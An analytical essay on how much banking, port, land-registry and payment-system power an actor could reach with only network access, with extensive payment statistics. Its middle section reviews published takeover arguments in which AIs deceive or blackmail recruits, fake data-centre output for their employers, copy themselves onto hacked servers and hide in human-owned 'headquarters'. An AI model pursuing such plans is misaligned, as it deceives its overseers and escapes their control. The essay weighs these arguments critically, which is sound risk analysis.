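# How Much Financial, Logistical and State Power Is Reachable Through Networked Systems

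## What it means to reach power through a network

Banks, ports and government offices now do much of their work through networked systems, meaning software that accepts instructions over a communications network and acts on them. A bank clerk can move money in another country without leaving her desk. A freight agent can use a laptop to transfer the right to collect a container, and in many places a lawyer can apply online to change a house's ownership record. How much power could someone gain with only a connection and the skill to use it, with no one on site and no position in any institution?

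Part of the dispute over the risks of advanced AI is about how much power a system could gain through a network. One side thinks an internet connection is enough for a sufficiently intelligent system to gain money, labour and eventually political power. The other thinks power depends on places, people and institutions that cannot be accessed through a network. The two sides can easily misunderstand each other, because "it could get into the banking system" may mean anything from reading a balance to coercing a government. Criminals and hostile states face the same limits, and most of the evidence comes from their activities.

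### A payment across a border

Suppose a firm in Kenya owes a Dutch supplier $10,000, and the two firms' banks hold no accounts with each other. The banks need a correspondent, which is a bank that holds an account for another bank and makes payments on its instructions. *Correspondent banking* (2016), a technical report by the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures, a standard-setting body of central banks, describes the steps. The payer's bank debits the payer's account, updates its own record of its dealings with the correspondent, and sends the correspondent a message. The correspondent debits the account of the payer's bank, credits the account of the supplier's bank, and sends a message to the supplier's bank. The supplier's bank then updates its records and credits the supplier's account. If the supplier's bank has no account with the correspondent, the correspondent can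 pay it through a payment system they both belong to, or the payment can pass through more correspondents.

Only messages travel through the network, while the money consists of balances, each on the ledger of the bank that owes it. *Contrasting Ledgers* (Leistra, 2026) describes an American dollar system in which every institution controls its own ledger, and the ledgers connect only because institutions hold accounts with one another. There is no master record in which an intruder could rewrite everyone's balance at once.

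Most messages between correspondents run over SWIFT, a Belgium-based cooperative whose network carries payment instructions between banks. SWIFT does not hold or move the money, and it describes itself as "neither a payment nor a settlement system". But it is a hub, meaning that an unusually large share of the network's traffic passes through it. It has more than 11,500 members, according to *Do Capital Controls Slow Cross-Border Payments in the Last Mile?* (DiCaprio, Miccoli and colleagues, 2026), and its lead overseer, the National Bank of Belgium (2024), writes of a "significant systemic dependency" on it. A forged SWIFT message is a request to a bank, and the theft succeeds only if that bank owes the supposed sender money and honours the request.

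Software can carry out every step so far, and people are involved mainly in the screening. Correspondents run monitoring systems to flag suspicious payments and compare names with sanctions lists. CPMI notes that they may have to block or reject a suspicious payment when the sending bank cannot supply more information about its customer. Receiving banks check payments too. DiCaprio and colleagues (staff of the IMF and of SWIFT) explain that in countries that restrict capital inflows, the receiving bank may verify the beneficiary's tax number, the purpose of the payment and supporting documents such as contracts or invoices. Some of this work is "not easily automated", and it takes from minutes to several days. Treasury Today reports that in some places the bank has to ask the customer whether the payment is expected.

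Cross-border payments are often delayed after they reach the destination bank. Swift (2024) reported that 90 percent of payments reach that bank within an hour, but according to Treasury Today's report on the same data, only 43 percent reach the customer's account in that time. CPMI's *SWIFT gpi data indicate drivers of fast cross-border payments* (2022) found that the median time on a route ranged from under five minutes to more than two days. Opening hours and batch processing cause part of the delay, so a slow payment does not prove that a person was looking at it.

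A payment reaches settlement finality when it is legally complete and the system's ordinary rules no longer allow anyone to cancel it. According to Leistra, this happens in FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment service, when the service sends the receiving bank notice that its Federal Reserve account has been credited. Courts and police may still pursue the money by other means.

The supplier can now withdraw cash, which requires someone to be at a machine or a counter. He can also pay a remote contractor or rent computers in a data centre, which takes only further instructions. The last step of a payment is therefore physical for some purposes and digital for others.

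### A container leaves the port

Shipping lines at Rotterdam used to email the customer a PIN code for each import container, and the code often passed through many people before it reached the haulier. In principle, anyone who had it could drive to the terminal and take the container, according to Maritime Professional's *Port of Rotterdam Rolls Out New Container Security System* (2024). The port has since replaced the codes with a scheme called Secure Chain. The right to collect now passes digitally, on a platform run by Portbase, from the shipping line to the shipper, to any forwarder, and finally to the truck, rail or barge operator. Only an authorised operator can announce the visit and collect the container, according to Portbase's *Secure chain*. Under the process described in Maersk's *Secure chain new container release process in Port of Rotterdam* (2024), the customer registers,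 authorises another organisation if a third party handles the transport, and has that organisation nominate the operator, who receives a pick-up code.

A person with the right logins could do all of this from another continent, but someone has to be at the gate to collect the container. Hapag-Lloyd ties a truck's pick-up right to one driver through his CargoCard, an identity card that also opens the terminals, while for barge and rail the right depends on the company's identity, according to the carrier's *Secure Container Release*. By June 2025, all the deepsea terminals at the Maasvlakte, the port's seaward extension, were matching the code on the card with the record in Portbase, according to Transport Journal's *Maasvlakte completes secure chain rollout* (2025). Customs officers may also want to open the container first. At Antwerp, a platform similar to Portbase displays data from the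 shipping agent, the terminal and customs side by side, according to logistics.public.lu's *Port of Antwerp*, so a false entry in one set might not match the others.

Moving the container therefore requires a crane, a lorry, a driver and a card, but the driver need not know what is going on. Haulage firms take orders from strangers every day, and they would send a lorry for a false order that looked proper, just as they would for a real one. This dependence on people differs from that at the customs desk, where an officer has the power to refuse.

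### A change of title and an eviction

The second kind of dependence is on sign-off, the approval by an authorised person that a rule or procedure requires before an act takes effect. Sign-off is common in official decisions.

In a country with a central land register, a conveyancer transfers a house by filing an application. The registry checks the deed and the parties' identities, and a registrar approves the change. Someone who stole the conveyancer's login could file an application but would still need the registrar's approval. Someone who broke into the registry's database might be able to change the entry directly, without any official approving it. The register would then name a new owner, though in many systems a court or the registry could restore the old entry once the real owner complained. If the registry lets software approve routine applications, even approval depends only on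 data, and the thief would have to make the application look routine.

The family, meanwhile, is still in the house. In England and Wales, an owner whose occupier refuses to leave generally has to obtain a possession order from a court and have bailiffs enforce it. Software can file the claim, list the hearing and issue the paperwork. A judge decides a contested case, and bailiffs then go to the house with a locksmith because they believe the order is genuine. A forged order could in principle trick them into evicting the family, much as the false transport order tricks the driver, but here the occupiers have good reason to ring the court.

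### Access, control and what comes after

A hypothetical theft shows how far apart the stages can be. An intruder gets the password of a payments clerk at Northmere, a small bank. She now has access, which here means the ability to give a system instructions that it accepts, with or without permission.

If she uses it to lock the bank's payment software, she has achieved disruption, which means stopping or damaging what a system does without being able to direct it. Northmere cannot pay anyone, but she gains no money. A bank that cannot send payments on Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, still receives them, so its balance grows, as Money and Banking's *Cyber Risk, Financial Stability and the Payments System* explains.

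Suppose instead that she sends $20 million to accounts abroad. She has control, which means directing what a system does so that it serves the actor's purpose. By the next morning Northmere has noticed, and the receiving banks freeze $17 million. Retention means keeping a gain after others have noticed it and tried to undo it, so she has retained $3 million. She wants a warehouse full of computers, but sellers ask for company papers and a delivery address, and she gets only $1 million worth before the last account closes. Buying them is conversion, which means turning a digital gain into something usable elsewhere, such as cash, goods, labour or obedience. No government has to change its plans because of her computers, so she has no strategic leverage, which is power large and lasting enough to change what a major state or market can do against the actor's will.

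The stages need not come in this order. A thief who spends at once has converted what she stole before anyone tests whether she can retain it. A blackmailer converts disruption into money without directing the victim's system. If he can repeat the attack at will and the victim is a power grid, disruption alone might amount to leverage. The stages have separate names because claims about them need separate evidence; proving that someone got in, for example, does not prove that they kept anything.

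### Flows and stocks

The largest payment systems settle trillions of dollars a day, but the amount a thief can take at any moment depends on how much money is there at the time (a stock), not on how much passes through in a day (a flow).

*Liquidity Effects of the Events of September 11, 2001* (McAndrews and Potter, 2002) gives a small example in which three banks each make one payment during the day and are not allowed to overdraw.

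| Time | Payment | Bank A holds | Bank B holds | Bank C holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | none | $50 | $50 | $0 |
| 10:00 | A pays B $50 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| 12:00 | B pays C $75 | $0 | $25 | $75 |
| 13:00 | C pays A $50 | $50 | $25 | $25 |

The payments add up to $175, but the three banks never hold more than $100 between them. A thief in full control of Bank B could send $50 at opening, $100 at eleven o'clock or $25 in the afternoon, but never $175 at once. If he sent the $100 at eleven, Bank C would not receive its $75 at noon and could not pay Bank A, so both banks would have reason to ask questions within hours.

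The real ratios have been far more extreme. McAndrews and Potter report that in August 2001 Fedwire carried more than $1.6 trillion a day while banks held about $15 billion in their accounts at the Federal Reserve. Banks keep much larger balances there today, so that ratio no longer holds, but the same mechanism still operates. CHIPS, a large-value system owned by private banks, settles an average of $1.9 trillion each business day, and in 2024 it settled $29 for every $1 of funding, according to its operator, The Clearing House. That implies a pool of about $65 billion. The pool is held in a joint account at the Federal Reserve. Under the rules Leistra describes, the operator cannot take possession of the money and may pay it out only to the banks that fund the system.

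Credit can raise what a bank is able to send above its balance, but only up to a limit. The Federal Reserve (2012) set a ceiling on each bank's overdraft during the day, the net debit cap, by a simple formula:

net debit cap = cap multiple × capital measure

A bank's overdraft cap was a multiple of its capital measure. The multiple ran from 0 for banks in weak condition or without regular access to central bank lending, through 0.4 and 1.125, to 2.25 for the highest category. A bank with a capital measure of $100 million could overdraw by up to $225 million in the highest category and not at all in the lowest. Most account holders fell into a class whose cap was $10 million or a fifth of the capital measure, whichever was less. Some banks could pledge collateral to overdraw more, and the regional Reserve Banks could monitor and restrict accounts. The Federal Reserve has since amended the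 policy, but under a later Federal Register notice, the cap on unsecured overdrafts still depends on a bank's capital.

A thief inside one bank can send roughly that bank's balance plus its unused credit, less any amount the bank's own limits block. This may be a few million dollars at a small bank and could be many billions at the largest, and incoming payments refill the account during the day. Money and Banking reports that the five most active of about 6,500 institutions on Fedwire sent close to half of all payments by value in 2018. An attacker who stopped one of those five would interrupt an enormous volume of payments without gaining any of the money.

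### Digital activity and reachable power

Statistics can show what share of payments, bookings or applications people make electronically, but that share alone is not enough to determine how much power is reachable that way.

The digital share of a process can overstate or understate how much of it is reachable through a network. Suppose an office issues building permits in ten steps, nine done in software and the tenth an inspector's signature. The process is 90 percent digital, but someone with only network access cannot issue a single permit. If the office changes that one step and lets software sign routine applications, which make up 95 percent of the total, then 95 percent of permits become reachable. Conversely, in a country where most people pay in cash, the digital share of purchases is small, but if all the banks that stock the cash machines depend on a single settlement system,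 an attacker who stops it can affect nearly every shop. Reach also depends on whether other people can refuse, reverse the act or go back to paper, which a count of electronic transactions does not measure.

Different kinds of evidence therefore measure different things. Official statistics on payments, cash and internet access bear on the digital share, as do surveys of ports and supply chains, counts of online government services, and field experiments in which officials adopted new systems. Market data and trading accidents bear on what software can move before anyone steps in. Records of bank and cryptocurrency thefts bear on control and conversion, and legal and technical records of reversed transactions bear on retention. Ransomware attacks on hospitals and accidental outages help measure disruption. The closest evidence on strategic leverage comes from cases in which states cut an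 adversary off from a hub, though those states were backed by courts and police. Tests and incidents involving AI agents show what current systems do once they have access. People argued the case from first principles before any of this evidence existed.

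## Arguments about what an actor with only network access could achieve

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the "cognitive superpowers" that an AI far more capable than any human could have. Holden Karnofsky summarises them in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes. In his summary, such an AI could hack into software across the world, manipulate people and quickly make vast wealth. It could do the research needed to build a better AI, and plan well enough to avoid any takeover attempt that humans might detect and stop. It could also develop weapons that are cheap and quick to build yet stronger than existing armies.

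Most of this takes only computers and a network connection, although someone or something still has to build the weapons. The argument assumes a system vastly more capable than people, so a reader who doubts that such a system can exist has little reason to accept the rest. Karnofsky thinks the danger remains without that assumption.

### Several hundred million remote workers

Karnofsky starts with an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and no more. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that such systems would cooperate with one another against humans, and he leaves why they would to other essays. His argument is mainly about how many of these systems there could be.

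Developing an AI system, or "training" it, takes far more computation than running it afterwards. Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computation an AI with human-level abilities might need. He assumes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to train the system and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run one copy:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

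The computing power that trained the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is roughly 6 percent of the world's working-age population, which Karnofsky puts at 5 billion, and more than 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces, including reserves. He expects the copies to earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the same machines, which could increase their number to billions.

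The estimated number of copies is sensitive to the inputs. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes about a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate, and substituting her figure would cut the number to about 30 million. He notes that using all of her central estimates together would raise the number instead. The workforce is very large in either case, but the calculation does not show what so many workers could achieve through a network, or whether people would let them keep what they earned.

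### From a connection to a safe building

Karnofsky asks the reader to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who want to bring down our civilisation but can reach us only through the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and therefore about AIs without bodies too.

The comparison leaves out an important difference. Unlike the other planet, the buildings that house an AI's computers are on Earth, where police could find and raid them. Karnofsky accepts that people could switch off the servers and that this would make things harder for the AIs, but he doubts it would stop them. He expects the AIs to look for property that is safe from shutdown.

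In Karnofsky's scenario, copies of an AI might begin by making money from trading or research. They could then use honest promises, deception or threats to recruit people to rent servers and buy buildings in their own names. They would not need recruits for some purchases, such as cloud computing, which customers can rent without appearing in person. Karnofsky calls the result an "AI headquarters". It would belong to a human on paper, so the authorities might not notice it, and a fairly small site could house a very large number of copies. The copies would use it to earn more money, recruit more people, break into other computers and eventually make robots and weapons. At some point governments might hesitate to attack the site, much as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

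Renting the building counts as conversion. The headquarters is meant to secure retention, and a site that governments dare not attack would give its occupants strategic leverage.

Karnofsky also describes how AIs could start without acquiring any new property. AIs already working for a company could fake their output so that the company believed its data centre was earning a profit, while they used it for themselves. He does not think humans would be safe if they ran only a few AIs, because a single system could break into enough servers to make some copies of itself, find a few human allies and earn the money to rent more servers.

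Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), that an AI with direct use of the internet "can do anything a remote human worker or hacker could do from their computer". It could get people to help by paying, tricking or blackmailing them, or just by asking. They point out that some crime bosses have run their empires from prison. The AI could also take over robots, which they think are limited more by software than by hardware. They add that a superintelligent AI might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

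An AI with human skills could, almost by definition, do what a remote worker can do, but it would also face a remote worker's limits. Many banks will not open an account for a remote worker without proof of identity, and her employer can dismiss her and cut off her access. The comparison with an imprisoned crime boss is also imperfect. He usually built his organisation before he went to prison, and its members know that his friends outside can punish them. An AI that started with only a network connection would have to build an organisation from nothing. It could still buy ordinary services from people who owed it no loyalty, just as a false transport order can send an honest driver to a port.

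### Intelligence and its surroundings

"The impossibility of intelligence explosion", a 2017 essay by François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, mainly disputes the idea that an AI could rapidly redesign itself to a superhuman level. Some of his reasons also apply to power. He argued that a mind works only as part of a larger system that includes a body, an upbringing, tools and a culture, and that "exceptional intelligence does not, on its own, confer you with proportionally exceptional power". He noted that people with very high IQs do not run the world, and he expected a superhuman brain in a human body to achieve about as much as a clever person does today. He added that when one part of a system improves, the other parts become bottlenecks and opposing forces appear.

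A cleverer intruder at the imaginary bank Northmere could not have increased its balance, and the receiving banks could still have frozen the transfers. But she might have chosen a richer bank or found a way to move the money before anyone noticed.

Yudkowsky replied to Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). He thinks human geniuses are a poor guide to what machines could do, because humans differ so little from one another. Einstein's brain, for example, was not 100 times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster. Similarly, the limits of the cleverest chimpanzee did not show that humans would never walk on the Moon. Yudkowsky also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go and passed the accumulated knowledge of human players in three days without studying their games. He concludes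 that the fact that no human has ever "eaten the stock market" does not show that an AI could not.

He replies that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks. An AI that could design its own biological machinery might no longer need most of what the human economy produces.

Yudkowsky is right that the range of human ability sets no limit on machines, but this does not show how much power a machine would get. Go is weak evidence on that question because its rules never change, both players see the whole board, and a program can play against itself as often as needed. To practise against a bank's fraud team, an AI would need either an accurate model of the team or a series of real attempts that might get it detected.

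Another of Yudkowsky's examples can also be used against his own side. Chollet had credited progress to civilisation as a whole rather than to single minds. Yudkowsky pointed to a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves on an online forum, and concluded that humans combine their thinking badly, partly because speech is so slow. If so, the number of copies in Karnofsky's calculation means little by itself. The copies would have to work together better than the chess players did, which they might, since they could exchange information much faster.

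### Capability and power

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the institutional side of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment" and distinguish it from capability, which is how well a system performs tasks. They argue that AI becomes dangerous when growing capability brings it power and that power leads to a loss of human control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep rising, but want to keep capable systems from gaining power. They think people who fear superintelligence have given up on this and hope instead to give those systems harmless goals.

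Narayanan and Kapoor suggest methods that engineers already use. A company can give each program only the permissions its task needs, audit it before and during use, and watch for unusual behaviour. It can also install circuit breakers that stop operations when a measurement passes a set threshold, and design systems so that people can reverse what the software does. Although Narayanan and Kapoor look to institutions for safety, they have little faith in requiring a person to approve every action, because this would remove most of the benefit of automation. The approver would either approve actions without checking them or lose out to a less careful competitor.

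They also expect institutions to hand over important work slowly, over decades. Factory owners took about 40 years to get large productivity gains from electricity, because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. In medicine, a tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Experiences like these make organisations cautious, so they give their software less authority that could be misused.

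This is a good argument about systems that institutions choose to install. It is much weaker against an outsider, because a hospital can't restrict what a stranger's software attempts the way it restricts its own. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, writing that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". The risk from outsiders then depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same tools.

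Kapoor and Narayanan recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, and draw on the history of computer security. Automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them. These tools have helped defenders a lot, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems than intruders do. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the change was not painless, recalling that 15-year-olds were once able to bring down leading shopping and search sites. They also say that many schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended today.

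In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's slow timetable for AI adoption. It argues that the boldest adopters set the pace and that people often start using AI without waiting for their institutions to decide. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. It considers AI companies, governments and armed forces the most important adopters. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their analysis, which is a serious gap in assessing whether a system could take power by force.

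The figures for doctors and officials show that they consult AI, which is different from giving it authority. A doctor who asks a chatbot about a treatment still writes the prescription herself. If she began signing whatever it proposed, her approval would become the rubber stamp that Narayanan and Kapoor warn about.

The AI Futures Project also expects that AI companies with superintelligence could use it to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) object to this kind of writing about advanced AI, in which human institutions seem to simply dissolve. Their objection is fair when a writer predicts a result without explaining the steps that lead to it. A superintelligent adviser might well draft a better licensing law, but a legislature would still have to pass it, and people who benefit from the current law would have reasons to oppose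 the change.

### Which premises carry the weight

The two sides often fail to address each other's points because they argue differently. Sceptics tend to take one plan and attack its weakest step, while Karnofsky offers his plans only as examples and warns against relying on any single way of stopping them.

A weak premise that all the plans share can damage the case much more than a weak step in one plan. Suppose, for illustration, that a plan has four steps, each with an 80 percent chance of working if the earlier ones have worked. The whole plan then has a 41 percent chance of working (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and with five independent plans like it, the chance that at least one works is 93 percent. But if every plan needs a hidden base, and there is a 90 percent chance that governments can find any such base in time, the chance that at least one works cannot exceed 10 percent, however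 many plans there are.

Careful argument can identify those shared premises. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* attributes much of the force of the classic arguments for AI risk to the assumption that AIs could take over the world easily, and finds that an AI's choices become more complicated without it. Argument alone cannot establish whether the assumption is true. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor remark that contradictory worldviews can each seem almost tautological to the people who hold them. People's motives cannot settle the question either. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the popularity of Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay mainly to people wanting it to be true. That may be right, but it would not show that the essay is wrong.

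Four factual premises do most of the work in this dispute.

Both sides agree that an AI could do a great deal of office work through a network, but they disagree about whether it could take the decisive steps that way. Skeptics point out that new weapons need factories, materials, testing and skills that engineers learn only by practice. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar point about biological attacks, which require materials, equipment and practical know-how as well as information. The other side can reply that greater intelligence reduces the need for trial and error and that human helpers could do the manual work.

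Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction is relevant to recruiting a conspirator. Even if it is correct, it does not apply to ordinary hiring, because a technician who accepts a fair price for a routine job is not acting against his interests as far as he can tell.

Another disputed premise is that the actor could keep its gains. Governments can freeze an AI's accounts, block its transfers, blockade any territory it holds and cut off its trade. Even the ruler of a large country, with an army and a tax system, can struggle to get his way under sanctions. Karnofsky would answer that the AIs' property would be in human names and spread over many sites, some hidden, and that the scale of the threat could stay unclear while the AIs grew stronger.

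Staying hidden limits what the actor can do, however. A warehouse full of servers attracts little attention while it looks like any other business, but once its occupants start making weapons or threatening ministers, someone has a reason to look for it. The actor therefore has to become strong enough to survive discovery before it does anything that leads to discovery, and nobody can tell from first principles whether that is possible.

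The two sides also differ on whether an attacker could turn disruption into control. Karnofsky writes of AIs that could "disable or control" most other people's equipment, as though the two were nearly interchangeable. An attacker who disabled every army's computers would still not have an army. He could blackmail their governments, but they would have to believe he would keep his word, and they would refuse if they could more easily repair the damage themselves. Disruption is far more useful to an actor that already has some physical force, because it only needs to make its opponents weaker than itself. This premise therefore depends partly on whether the actor has kept its earlier gains.

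The disagreement is more about how fast dependence on networks will grow than about whether it will. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan observes that most knowledge work now goes through the internet, which would have sounded crazy when the internet was new. He predicts that generative AI will come to mediate most of it too, and notes that the shift to the internet took a few decades. The AI Futures Project expects AI to begin a cycle of self-improvement within two to ten years of its 2025 essay, and thinks the resulting systems would overturn most calculations about what AI cannot do.

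Growing dependence on networked systems would put more within an intruder's reach. It would also make shutdown more disruptive, since a society that ran its hospitals and factories with AI would lose much of their output if it switched the AI off. But a country can put nearly all its payments and records online and still keep some cash in circulation, along with paper forms and staff who know how to use them. How much power an attacker gains from the change depends heavily on whether anyone keeps funding these backups once they are rarely needed.

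## Statistics on payments, cash, informal work and internet access

Cash is the most familiar backup for electronic payments, and many Americans now use it as one. In 2025 the average American consumer made 47 payments a month and used cash for six of them, or 14 percent, according to O'Brien and Phelps's *2026 Findings from the Diary of Consumer Payment Choice* (2026). People who would rather pay some other way made about 70 percent of the in-person cash payments. In 2016 the average consumer made 14 cash payments a month, according to Digital Transactions' *Fed Payments Diary* (2026).

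Cash makes up a much smaller share of the value of payments than of their number, because people use it mostly for small purchases. Its share of American payments can be 14 percent, 4 percent or almost zero, depending on what one counts.

### What American consumers report

The Diary is a Federal Reserve survey. In the Atlanta Fed podcast *We're at a Cusp Now in Payments* (2026), the payments researcher Claire Greene explains that the University of Southern California recruits the panel by postal address so that people without a phone or an internet connection can be selected. Participants go online each evening and report every payment they made that day, including the amount, method and type of payee. O'Brien and Phelps had 6,079 participants in 2025, who each kept the diary for three assigned days in October.

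People remember today's payments better than last month's, but a three-day diary can easily miss rare, large payments. The survey therefore measures the number of payments more precisely than their total value. *2024 Survey and Diary of Consumer Payment Choice* (Foster, Greene and Stavins, 2025) estimates that the average number of payments in October 2024 was 48.2, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 47.1 to 49.4. It estimates their average total value at $6,867, with an interval of about $6,190 to $7,544, which is four times as wide relative to the estimate.

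Foster and colleagues count only payments made straight from a bank account as "electronic" and group cards separately, so by their definition 14 percent of payments in 2024 were electronic. Cards also run on networked systems, and including them raises the share to about 80 percent of payments and 78 percent of their value. Most of the remaining payments were made by cash or cheque, and software handles many of the cheques once a bank receives them.

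Cash use differs more between groups than it used to. In 2016, cash accounted for about a third of payments at every age. O'Brien and Phelps found that by 2025 people aged 55 and over used it for 19 percent of their payments and people under 25 for only 6 percent. The share was 21 percent in rural areas and 12 percent in cities, and it was nearly twice as high in households earning less than $100,000 as in richer ones. If card networks failed, young people in cities would therefore have the least practice at paying another way. Older, poorer and rural people would suffer most if shops stopped taking cash.

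### Payments between banks and companies

Consumer surveys leave out most of the money, which banks and companies send over Fedwire and CHIPS. Fedwire settles transfers one at a time, each settlement is immediate and final, and a single transfer can be as large as $9,999,999,999.99, according to the Federal Register (2025). Fedwire carried an average of $4.5 trillion a day in 2024, according to the Federal Reserve's *Payment System and Reserve Bank Oversight*. By July 2025 its operator, Federal Reserve Financial Services, put the daily average above $4.7 trillion.

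CHIPS has only 42 participants. It settled $2.014 trillion a day in 2025 and $2.213 trillion a day in the first four months of 2026, according to The Clearing House's *CHIPS® Network Volume and Value Statistics* (2026).

The Automated Clearing House (ACH) network handles wages, bills and transfers between companies, mostly in batches. Nacha's *2025 ACH Network Volume and Value* (2026) reports 35.2 billion payments worth $93 trillion for the year. The federal government also relies on ACH, and the Federal Reserve processed 1.87 billion government ACH transactions worth $9.2 trillion in 2025. FedNow is still much smaller than the other systems, settling 8.4 million payments worth $853 billion in 2025, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedNow® Service Volume and Value Statistics* (2026).

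| System | Year | Payments in the year | Value in the year | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fedwire | 2024 | 210 million | about $1,130 trillion | about $5.4 million |
| CHIPS | 2025 | 158 million | $503 trillion | $3.2 million |
| ACH | 2025 | 35.2 billion | $93 trillion | about $2,600 |
| FedNow | 2025 | 8.4 million | $0.85 trillion | about $101,000 |

The annual value for Fedwire is its daily average multiplied by 251 business days. Although the years differ slightly, Fedwire and CHIPS carry about 1 percent of the payments in the table and about 95 percent of the value. Similarly, wires made up 90 percent of the combined value of wires, ACH transfers and cheques at the 100 largest American deposit-taking institutions in 2022, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *New Fed Data*.

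These counts have no sampling error because they come from the operators' own records, but they measure flows and so include the same money many times. Some transfers settle share or bond trades, which software now largely conducts, and others repay loans between banks. Together, the two large systems move roughly $30 trillion, equal to a year of American economic output, in about five business days, which indicates how heavily banks depend on them.

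### The same cash, counted three ways

Foster and colleagues' figures for October 2024 show how much the choice of measure matters. The average consumer made about 6.75 cash payments, worth $253 in total.

Share by number: 6.75 ÷ 48.2 = 14 percent

Share by value: $253 ÷ $6,867 = 3.7 percent

The average cash payment was $38, against $453 for a payment straight from a bank account.

If October was a typical month, the roughly 267 million adults in the United States paid about $810 billion in cash over the year, while the large-value payment systems Fedwire and CHIPS moved about $1,590 trillion in 2024.

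Consumers' cash relative to large-value payments: $0.81 trillion ÷ $1,590 trillion = 0.05 percent

The 3.7 percent figure slightly understates the share of spending that people do in cash. Someone who buys lunch with a credit card records the spending twice in the diary, once at the restaurant and again when she pays the card bill. Card bills make up about a quarter of the value that consumers reported. Leaving them out would raise the cash share to about 5 percent, still far below 14 percent.

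The number of payments is a better guide to power over households than their value. A family that cannot buy groceries is not helped by its mortgage payment going through, even if that payment is worth thirty trips to the supermarket. Cash made up only about 20 percent of in-person payments in 2025, so an attacker who stopped every card and bank payment would interrupt most of the in-person payments Americans make.

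The harm would then depend on whether people could switch to cash. O'Brien and Phelps found that 76 percent of consumers carried some cash on at least one of their diary days, and that the average amount was $69. According to Foster and colleagues' figures, the average consumer spent about $44 a day on shopping and eating out in 2024, so $69 would have lasted less than two days. About 45 percent of consumers also kept cash at home, in the car or elsewhere. The rest would have needed a working cash machine or a bank branch.

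The value of payments matters far more for power over banks and large companies. A bank that could not send wires could not use the notes in its customers' wallets instead, and no company can settle a $50 million debt in cash in an afternoon. Cash could soften an outage for households for a day or two, but it would give the wholesale financial system almost no protection.

### Europe and India

People in the euro area use cash much more. The European Central Bank's *Study on the payment attitudes of consumers in the euro area (SPACE)* (2024) surveyed 50,000 people between September 2023 and June 2024. It found that cash accounted for 52 percent of payments at the point of sale, such as those in shops and restaurants, and 39 percent of their value in 2024, according to riskcompliance.biz's *Digital payments continue to rise, albeit at a slower pace* (2025). Cards had the largest share by value,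 at 45 percent. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the cash share by number was 79 percent in 2016, 72 percent in 2019 and 59 percent in 2022.

Europe's 39 percent and America's 3.7 percent are not directly comparable. The American total includes rent, mortgages, transfers to savings and card bills, which people almost never pay in cash, and the European figure excludes them. The nearest American equivalent to Europe's 52 percent is the 20 percent of in-person payments. That gap is still large, but much smaller than the gap between the headline figures.

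India has rapidly moved small payments onto a network. Its Unified Payments Interface (UPI) lets people send money between bank accounts by phone, often by scanning a code on a shop counter. The National Payments Corporation of India, which runs UPI, recorded about 186 billion payments in the year to March 2025, worth about 261 trillion rupees. By August 2025, the monthly count had passed 20 billion.

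UPI handled more than five times as many payments in a year as the ACH network carried in 2025, but the average UPI payment was only about 1,400 rupees, or $17. Those payments totaled roughly $3.1 trillion, which CHIPS settles in about a day and a half. An attacker who stopped UPI could disrupt the daily lives of hundreds of millions of people, even though the money involved would be small for a wholesale payment system.

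### Cash, workers and people outside the network

Some wealth and many people remain partly beyond the reach of these systems, though the usual statistics measure different kinds of distance from them.

Banknotes are money that no one can move or freeze remotely. At the end of 2024, $2.3 trillion in Federal Reserve notes and about €1.6 trillion in euro notes were outstanding. Deposits at American commercial banks are much larger, at about $18 trillion.

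Central banks know how many notes are outstanding but much less about who holds them. In the 2024 diary, the average consumer carried $67 and kept $306 elsewhere. Across all American adults, that comes to about $100 billion, or roughly 4 percent of US currency outstanding. Foreigners hold a large part of the rest, and companies hold some. A survey is also likely to miss the few people with very large hoards, who have good reasons not to disclose them. The stock of notes is therefore a poor guide to how well ordinary households could manage without cards.

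For its 2025 Global Findex survey, the World Bank interviewed about 145,000 adults in 141 economies. The survey found that 79 percent of the world's adults had an account in 2024, either with a bank or similar institution or with a mobile money provider. About 1.3 billion had none. In low- and middle-income countries, about six in ten adults had made or received a digital payment in the past year, and 42 percent had paid a merchant digitally. Someone who received a single welfare payment into an account and withdrew it all in cash counts as a user of digital payments. The survey therefore measures how many people the networks reach, but is a much weaker measure of how heavily people depend on them.

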